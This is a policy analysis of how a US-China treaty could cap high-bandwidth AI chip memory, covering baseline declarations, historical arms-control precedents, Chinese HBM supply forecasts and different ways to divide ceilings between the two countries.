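The obvious reason to under-declare a stockpile is to keep a reserve that doesn't count toward the ceiling. A party might also want to protect its suppliers, or to avoid revealing yields and production plans to a rival that still restricts its imports. If the agreement failed, the United States could use an honest Chinese declaration to find the weak points in its own export controls.

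A party gains from over-declaring if the agreement sets ceilings as a share of the baseline. Suppose each party may keep 80 percent of what it declares. Declaring 10 million gigabytes that don't exist would raise a party's ceiling by 8 million, enough for 100,000 H100s, and the party could meet much of its obligation to cut by "retiring" memory it never had. A party that declared a million stacks too many could also secretly make a million later and present them as old stock. Serial numbers and production dates would make this difficult, since a new Chinese stack can't easily pass for one that Samsung made in 2024.

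Parties have less incentive to over-declare or hide memory if the ceiling is fixed regardless of what they declare. A party that over-declares then only uses up its own allowance. A party may still have reason to hide memory, but mainly if it is close to its limit.

A third way to influence the baseline is to buy more memory before it takes effect, which is lawful and needs no false statement. The US government had signalled for nine months that HBM controls were coming. AI Frontiers counts 6 million stacks bought by Chinese firms before the announcement and another 7 million in the month that followed, which it values at more than $1 billion. If the first 6 million were spread over those nine months, the firms bought about ten times as fast after the announcement.

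AI Frontiers recommends giving very little advance notice of future export controls, even if this somewhat weakens agreement among allies. Treaty negotiators can't do the same. Their talks would probably last a year or more and the proposed limits would be public, so every party would know what to buy. Buyers would find less HBM for sale today than in 2024, because the leading makers have sold much of their output years ahead. They could still stockpile other things, such as chipmaking equipment. One analysis cited by AI Frontiers suggests that CXMT acquired enough equipment before the controls to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027.

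### Baselines in Iraq and in missile treaties

Iraq's declarations after the 1991 Gulf War show how a state can leave weapons out of a baseline declaration. The UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq declared some chemical weapons but denied making biological ones. Inspectors found the omission partly from foreign suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run a biological weapons programme.

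It was harder to verify what Iraq had destroyed. In 1991 it had secretly disposed of many weapons and kept few records, so it could never fully prove what had happened to them. The missing quantities became part of the American and British case for the 2003 invasion, after which search teams found only old remnants and no stockpiles of the kind the two governments had described. A treaty between the United States and China would face the same accounting problem, although the politics would be very different because the UN had imposed these declarations on a defeated country. Sellers' records can reveal a false declaration, but a country that declares its memory truthfully may still be disbelieved if it has no records of what it scrapped.

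US-Soviet and US-Russian missile treaties had better baselines. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, both sides listed their missiles and launchers by location, and inspectors visited the declared sites in the first few months to check the lists. Under New START, in force from 2011 to 2026, each missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier. The parties updated their data twice a year, and inspectors could check the identifiers against it. The treaty's limits were fixed numbers, so neither side could raise its limit by declaring more weapons.

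The 1987 treaty also had a gap that matters for memory held abroad. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, a type of Soviet missile that the treaty banned, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them too. The Soviet Union replied that it had transferred the missiles before signing and so did not have to declare them. The treaty survived the dispute, and the countries holding the missiles had destroyed them all by 2002. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this gap by making each member declare both the weapons it owns and any on territory it controls. The same rule would suit memory, because Chinese companies use data centres abroad and distributors can store stacks in warehouses in third countries.

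Memory stacks are harder to declare than missiles because of their size, number and commercial use. The superpowers had a few thousand missiles, which armies guarded and satellites could often see. China's stockpile began as 13 million stacks, each smaller than a postage stamp, which companies bought and used for ordinary business. A missile-style list with a serial number for every item is feasible for loose stacks, but a declaration of installed stacks would have to rely on counts of chips and on random samples.

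### Amnesty, full counting and a cut-off date

Under an amnesty, nobody would be punished for how they acquired memory declared by the deadline. This would matter even for the stacks bought before the HBM control, because the United States had restricted sales to Huawei since 2019 and the intermediaries may still fear prosecution. Without one, the people who know where the memory went would have good reason to keep it out of the declaration.

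The objection to an amnesty is that it rewards evasion and teaches companies to expect another one. AI Frontiers calls for the US government to punish firms that evaded the HBM control, as a warning to others. It also supports the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill from Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner that would pay whistleblowers out of the penalties. An agreement could combine the two approaches by offering amnesty until the deadline and then rewarding anyone who reports memory that a party did not declare. The amnesty is probably worthwhile if it happens only once, because an accurate count matters more to an arms-control agreement than a few prosecutions do.

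Parties should also be able to correct honest mistakes in their declarations for some time after the deadline. Albania found about 16 tonnes of chemical agent in an old bunker and declared it in 2003, years after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States then helped pay to destroy it. Albania might not have declared the agent if it had expected sanctions.

If old stock counts at full value, a gigabyte bought in 2024 uses as much of the cap as one bought later. China might ask for an exemption because its companies bought the memory before the rules changed. But an exemption would leave up to 2.6 million H100s' worth of memory outside the cap and reward every party that stockpiled during the negotiations. China could more fairly object that the old stacks are slow. Each delivers 0.4 TB/s in a 910C, so the whole stockpile equals 2.6 million H100s by capacity but only about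 1.6 million by bandwidth. A cap on bandwidth would automatically count the slower stacks for less.

When ceilings depend on what each party already has, a cut-off date can stop late buying from raising them. Only memory held before the date would help set a party's ceiling, and memory bought afterwards would still count against it. The date has to be in the past when negotiators announce it. If an agreement had used the day the United States announced its HBM control, the 7 million stacks China bought in the final month would not have raised its ceiling, whereas with a date at the end of that month, all of them would have.

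The difficulty is proving what a party held on a past date. A stack's identity gives the week it was made, so a stack made after the cut-off can't belong to the baseline. But one made before the cut-off might have spent months in Samsung's warehouse before a Chinese firm bought it, and only the seller's delivery records would show when it changed hands. Fixed ceilings avoid this problem because the parties need to know only what each has on the day of the declaration.

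## China's memory supply and the burden of equal caps

China makes so little HBM that an equal ceiling on accelerator memory could restrict the United States for years without restricting China. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and about 11 times as much in 2028. If the ceiling were low enough to restrict both countries, American chip designers would still get more performance from each gigabyte, because they have faster logic and will soon have much faster memory.

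### CXMT and the smaller makers

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is already a serious competitor in ordinary memory but is only starting in HBM. Its share of global DRAM revenue rose from 4 to 10 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 中 메모리 반도체 역습…2027년 글로벌 공급 판도 흔든다*. The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* describes small quantities of HBM3E, plans to expand in 2027, and tests by several Chinese chip designers, including Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon. In late October, Popa reported that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months.

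With a yield of 20 to 30 percent, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix, CXMT gets roughly a third as much working memory from the same number of dies. One of Reuters' sources, whom Popa cites, also said that CXMT's HBM3E performed closer to SK Hynix's older HBM3 than to its HBM3E. An HBM3 stack delivers up to 819 GB/s and an HBM3E stack up to about 1,228 GB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Huawei's 950DT needs 1,000 GB/s from each of its four stacks to reach its rated bandwidth of 4 TB/s. At HBM3 speed, the four stacks would deliver only 3.3 TB/s. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to close the gap with a custom design that departs from the industry standard.

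In June, Wang and colleagues modelled CXMT's yield for eight-layer HBM3, assuming that 35 percent of the dies and 70 percent of the stacks work. The overall yield is then about 25 percent, in the middle of the range Reuters later reported for HBM3E. They consider stacking the main obstacle, especially for taller stacks, although in their model CXMT loses more at the die stage than in stacking.

They also forecast how many wafers CXMT will be able to process each month.

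| End of year | All DRAM wafers per month | HBM wafers per month | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

By 2028, CXMT would have 12 percent of the world's HBM wafers, but less than 5 percent of the usable HBM if its yield were still 25 percent and its rivals' 70 percent. Digital Today reports a more ambitious plan for 60,000 HBM3 wafers a month in 2026, twice the number in the table. The lower number seems more believable because CXMT was still sending out samples in the autumn.

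CXMT also has a commercial reason to move slowly on HBM. An ordinary DRAM wafer yields more than three times as many bits as an HBM wafer and earns a higher margin. Its share-listing prospectus allocates 29.5 billion yuan to production lines and research without mentioning HBM. Wang and colleagues nevertheless forecast rapid growth because they expect the government to insist on it. DIGITIMES's *China elevates HBM and HBF in five-year plan* (2026) provides some support for this, reporting that China's new plan for the electronics industry makes HBM and high-bandwidth flash research priorities for the first time.

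The other Chinese makers add little HBM for now. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT. JHICC makes HBM2E with older equipment, mostly for testing and niche uses, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*, YMTC, a flash memory maker, is expected to focus on assembling stacks with local partners instead of competing with CXMT on DRAM.

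### Where Huawei's memory comes from

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Only about a sixth of them use Chinese HBM. The memory totals in the table follow from the number of chips and their specifications.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | Capacity, million GB | Bandwidth, million TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably Chinese, non-HBM | 750,000 | 96 | 1.20 |
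| 910C | Old stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 55 | 1.38 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 23 | 0.96 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 8 | 0.32 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 182 | 3.86 |

The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. The breakdown is less certain, especially the smuggling figures. Two distributors of Samsung memory had unusually high revenue, and Epoch AI treated the excess as sales of smuggled HBM, which it converted to gigabytes at an assumed $15 each. It calls the result highly speculative. Popa reports that buyers can pay several times more for HBM through unofficial channels, and that four Chinese chip designers, including Huawei, raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent in September as memory costs rose.

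China's starting position would depend greatly on which memory the cap counts. Nvidia's 2026 chips will have about 1.7 billion GB of memory, or 73 times as much as the Chinese HBM in Huawei's chips. If inspectors also counted the stockpiled and smuggled HBM and the 950PR's memory, the ratio would fall to about nine. An HBM-only cap could leave out more than half the memory in Huawei's new chips. Beijing might prefer such a cap because it would leave the 950PR unrestricted, but China would then have a much smaller baseline if the agreement set ceilings as a share of existing supply.

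### Seven million stacks or one and a half million

In February, AI Frontiers made a much higher forecast of about 7 million Chinese HBM "dies" in 2026, by which it must mean stacks.

Each 950DT has only four stacks, so Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips works out to 960,000 stacks. If 80 percent of packages work, Huawei needs 1.2 million stacks to make that many chips. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei gets three quarters of CXMT's output and all of XMC's, which implies that the two companies make about 1.55 million stacks for the year's chips. AI Frontiers forecasts four and a half times as many.

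Timing could explain most of the difference. Epoch AI allows for the production delay and for CXMT reaching 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of the year, which together cut its estimate by a factor of four. Without these adjustments, the same method would give about 6.2 million stacks, close to the AI Frontiers figure. AI Frontiers does not explain how it arrived at 7 million, so this is a guess, but multiplying the year-end monthly rate by twelve would give a similar number.

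News since then supports the lower estimate. Downing found in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. Even 240,000 chips may be too high an estimate for 2026, since most of the HBM3E that CXMT begins making in December will go into chips finished in 2027. An American negotiator who relied on the higher forecast could set a ceiling of 7 million stacks, expecting it to restrict China immediately, when it would let China quadruple its output.

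### An equal ceiling above and below China's supply

Epoch AI breaks Nvidia's lead over Huawei in total output into two factors that multiply together, its lead in usable HBM and its lead in performance per gigabyte. For Huawei, it counts only chips with Chinese HBM.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
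| Arithmetic speed per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |
| Total arithmetic speed | About 200 times | About 100 times |

In this forecast, China's memory supply catches up quickly, but its chips fall further behind. By then, Nvidia will be selling mostly Rubin Ultra chips, which have faster memory and far more logic per gigabyte. Huawei depends on the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which packs transistors about half as densely as TSMC does for Nvidia.

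Suppose a cap limits how many gigabytes of HBM each company may put in new chips in 2028. Huawei's domestic supply that year would be about 270 million GB, based on Epoch AI's estimate that ten times that supply would be worth just over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. Nvidia would have about 3 billion GB.

At a ceiling of 1 billion GB, Nvidia would have to give up two thirds of its memory, while Huawei could almost quadruple its supply before reaching the ceiling. Nvidia's lead in arithmetic speed would shrink from about 100 times to 33 times, entirely because of cuts on the American side.

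At a ceiling of 270 million GB, the two companies would have equal memory, but Nvidia would still have 2.9 times the bandwidth and nine times the arithmetic speed. Lowering the ceiling further would restrict both companies without changing those ratios, unless they redesigned their chips. With equally good software, Nvidia's lead would therefore be about threefold for decode and ninefold for pre-training. Nvidia's software is more mature, so the real lead would probably be larger.

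Nvidia's ninefold advantage in arithmetic speed per gigabyte depends heavily on a chip that it has not finished designing. Epoch AI assumes that Rubin Ultra will have 256 GB of memory, but reports have ranged from 192 GB to 1 TB. If the logic dies stayed the same, the advantage would be only a little over twofold with 1 TB and about twelvefold with 192 GB. A capacity cap would give Nvidia a reason to choose the smaller memory. Huawei could respond in the same way, but it would need more logic dies from SMIC, and their supply might become its new bottleneck.

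Nvidia and Huawei also don't fully represent their countries. Google, Amazon and AMD use HBM too, and Nvidia sells to customers worldwide. Chinese companies other than Huawei take a quarter of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and about a third in 2028. Under the shares that Epoch AI assumes, if all non-Chinese HBM went to American chip designers, their lead over all Chinese designers would be roughly 110-fold in 2026 and 17-fold in 2028. A cap on national holdings would have to count chips in the country where they are installed, including American chips in China, and cover the hardware both countries already have.

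### Equal in which unit

Once both sides reached the cap, the unit it was set in would matter as much as its level. The table uses Epoch AI's 2028 ratios to show how much of each quantity Nvidia would have for every unit Huawei had.

| Quantity both companies hold equally | Nvidia's capacity | Nvidia's bandwidth | Nvidia's arithmetic speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 1 | 2.9 | 9 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.34 | 1 | 3.1 |
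| Arithmetic speed | 0.11 | 0.32 | 1 |

An equal cap on memory capacity would favour the United States, because American companies could still use their advantage in logic and in faster memory. An equal cap on bandwidth would remove their advantage in decode and reduce their advantage in arithmetic to about threefold. An equal cap on arithmetic speed would favour China, whose chips would have about nine times the memory and three times the bandwidth for the same number of operations per second.

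Beijing would therefore have good reason to prefer a bandwidth cap, or the FLOP/s limit in most existing proposals, to a capacity cap. In 2026 the choice between capacity and bandwidth would hardly have mattered to it, because Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's. If negotiators chose a unit based on today's chips, that unit could favour one side two years later.

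### Four ways to divide the allowance

Equal ceilings are only one option. The table applies several rules to the 2028 forecast, assuming that each company uses as much of its allowance as it can. The freeze limits each company to its 2026 supply of memory. The ratio is the one the Washington Naval Treaty set between the American and Japanese battle fleets.

| Rule | Nvidia, million GB | Huawei, million GB | Nvidia's lead in memory | Nvidia's lead in arithmetic speed |
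|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 3,000 | 270 | 11 times | 100 times |
| Equal ceilings of 1,000 | 1,000 | 270 | 3.7 times | 33 times |
| Equal ceilings of 270 | 270 | 270 | None | 9 times |
| Equal cuts of 50% | 1,500 | 135 | 11 times | 100 times |
| Freeze at 2026 supply | 1,700 | 23 | 73 times | 660 times |
| Ratio of 5 to 3 | 450 | 270 | 1.7 times | 15 times |

Equal ceilings would give Beijing formal parity, which matters to a government that objects to American limits on its technology. A high ceiling would also require no cuts from China at first, so Washington would see an agreement in which only American companies had to cut back. Washington could accept a low ceiling more easily on strategic grounds, since the United States would keep most of its advantage per gigabyte, but Nvidia would have to give up 91 percent of its memory supply. The South Korean companies that sell HBM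 to Nvidia would also object.

Equal percentage cuts would preserve the American lead in proportional terms. That makes them attractive to Washington but hard for Beijing to accept, since Chinese officials could reasonably say that the lead exists partly because of American export controls. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed the idea of halving their countries' strategic nuclear weapons in 1985, but their arsenals were roughly comparable. Halving two very unequal supplies leaves the weaker party proportionally just as far behind and with less to spare.

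**A freeze** is the worst of these rules for China, because its supply is growing faster from a much lower base. Holding supply at the 2026 level would cut the Chinese HBM available to Huawei in 2028 by 91 percent, but Nvidia's HBM by only 43 percent. China would want to delay the start, because each year of delay would improve its position. A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union led to a similar dispute, because it froze the number of missile launchers at a higher level for the Soviet Union. In response, Congress asked that any future treaty give the United States equal numbers.

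**A fixed ratio** lets negotiators recognise that one side is ahead without preserving the whole gap. In 1922 the United States and Britain each accepted a limit of 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratios roughly followed the navies' existing relative strength, but the United States, Britain and Japan had to scrap or cancel many large ships to meet the limits. A ratio of 5 to 3 for memory, like that between the American and Japanese limits, would give China a far larger share than its actual supply does, so the United States would probably open with something closer to 10 to 1.

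Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage but accepted 60 in return for a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The promise made the smaller fleet more useful close to home. Many Japanese naval officers still considered the ratio humiliating, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which ended two years later. China would likewise want something in return for a lower ceiling, and the agreement could fail once China was able to exceed that ceiling.

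Tonnage also meant roughly the same thing in each navy, whereas a gigabyte of memory comes with less computing power on Chinese chips than on Nvidia's. China could argue that if the ratio is meant to balance computing power, it should have the higher memory cap. It would need nine times as many gigabytes to match Nvidia's arithmetic speed in 2028. The United States would be very unlikely to agree to that, but the argument would make it difficult to defend a lower Chinese cap as a technical correction. A ratio in terabytes per second would avoid part of the problem.

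### China's requests to ease the controls

The United States could offer China HBM. In August 2025, Chinese officials told experts in Washington that they wanted the restrictions on it relaxed as part of a trade deal, according to Dawn's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report. Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) quotes an unnamed insider who objected that this would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC". The objection is strong as long as memory is what limits Huawei's production, because each extra stack would let Huawei use logic dies that it otherwise could not.

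China may now be less eager to ask for looser export controls. The US trade representative said the leaders had not discussed chip export controls at their May 2026 summit, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to China's progress towards self-sufficiency, and adds that the two governments agreed to resume official talks on AI.

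In November, Beijing promised "necessary measures" after Washington again restricted Chinese access to AI chips (Stan (2026), *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*). A few days later, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and pledged more cooperation on AI. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that China badly needed to stop the succession of new controls (China Money Network (2026), *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*). So relief from export controls probably still has value in negotiations, even if China asks for it less openly.

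An equal ceiling would make those controls harder to justify, because Beijing would ask why the United States should stop it from buying memory that the treaty allowed it to hold. China would have a right that it could not use for years unless Washington lifted the controls, in which case it could reach the ceiling much sooner.

In Epoch AI's smuggling scenario, Huawei obtains ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028 and uses both. It would then have about as much memory as Nvidia, but still only about 11 percent of Nvidia's arithmetic output. Legal imports of the same amount should have a similar effect, provided SMIC could make enough logic dies. But newer imported HBM would also give Huawei more bandwidth per gigabyte, so American companies would lose much of their remaining lead in decode. Selling China memory within a ceiling would therefore be a smaller concession for Washington if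 it mainly feared larger training runs than if it feared how many AI agents China could run.

### Building up to the ceiling

A cap can also encourage the growth it is supposed to prevent. If a treaty permits a billion gigabytes a year, officials can treat that number as a target and use it to win money for new factories. This could matter in China, where CXMT currently has better commercial uses for its wafers. Similarly, the US Navy stayed well below several treaty limits through the 1920s, and in 1934 Congress authorised construction up to those limits.

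Equal ceilings on nuclear weapons drew the same criticism. At Vladivostok in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that each could have 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads, more than either had at the time. Critics complained that the two governments had approved an arms race in advance.

The best reply is that China's memory supply is growing anyway. Wang and colleagues forecast that, without a treaty, CXMT's HBM capacity will rise twentyfold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei's output reaches 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, which implies 1.1 to 1.7 billion GB of memory at the specifications Epoch assumes for Huawei's chip that year. A billion-GB ceiling that restricted only Nvidia in 2028 could therefore keep Huawei from growing past that level in 2030.

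The objection still holds for a ceiling far above China's supply, because the United States would have to cut immediately, while the ceiling would restrain China only later, if China stayed in the agreement. Staged limits would reduce that risk. The treaty could raise China's allowance by a set amount each year while lowering the American one, and postpone each American cut until inspectors had confirmed that China was within its current limit. China would have to accept a lower limit than the United States for several years, and would probably demand a date for parity and the right to buy foreign HBM in the meantime.
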